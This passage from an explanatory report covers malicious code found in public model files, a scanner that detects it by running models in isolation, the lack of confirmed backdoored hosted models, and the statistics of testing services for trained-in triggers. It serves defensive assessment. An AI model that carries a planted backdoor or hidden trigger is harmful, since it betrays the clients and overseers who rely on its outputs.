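### Harmful code in published model files

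The evidence that attackers put malicious code into model files is much firmer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models scanned there.

The ModelShield scanner loads each model in an isolated process, gives it an artificial input and records the model's requests to the operating system. It then compares these requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as opening a connection that lets an outsider control the computer. A typical scan takes 12.3 seconds. On a separate test collection, ModelShield produced no false alarms but missed harmful code that did not run during the scan. Four existing scanners, which inspect a file without running it, caught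 between 29% and 93% of the 41 models.

Ali and Case single out two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an outsider control of the computer, and had been online undetected for three days and downloaded 108 times when they found it. The other gathered information about the computer and sent it elsewhere. These two are strong evidence of malicious intent, because a task such as recognising a stop sign does not require giving an outsider control of the computer.

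These findings do not measure how common trained-in backdoors are, because a model like Gu and colleagues' sign classifier would pass the scan. The rate of one in 2,600 is therefore not an estimate of π, the unknown share of rented services with a backdoor.

A client who rents a model can still ask whether the provider scans the models it downloads. Scanning would protect the provider's computers and any client data on them.

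### Confirmed cases

As of 5 December 2026, none of these audits and incidents had produced a confirmed case of a deliberately backdoored commercial hosted model. Gao and colleagues found altered models but no evidence of malice, and the causes of the Qwen and DeepSeek behaviour remained unproven. The malicious files on Hugging Face were deliberate attacks, but they were downloads containing harmful code, not hosted models with trained-in triggers. Similarly, Pogorelec reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique.

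To confirm a backdoor in a hosted model, an investigator would need to find a trigger that predictably changes the model's behaviour, and evidence that somebody planted it, such as poisoned training files, an edited copy of the weights or testimony from an insider. A client can search for the trigger by querying the model, but the provider or its suppliers will usually have any evidence that it was planted.

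The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that backdoors are rare. Suppose a tester examined 300 randomly chosen services with a detector that catches 90% of backdoors, and found none. At the 95% confidence level, up to 1.1% of services could still have a backdoor. The client with $5 million at stake, who should reject any service with a risk above 0.4%, would still need to test a service before renting it.
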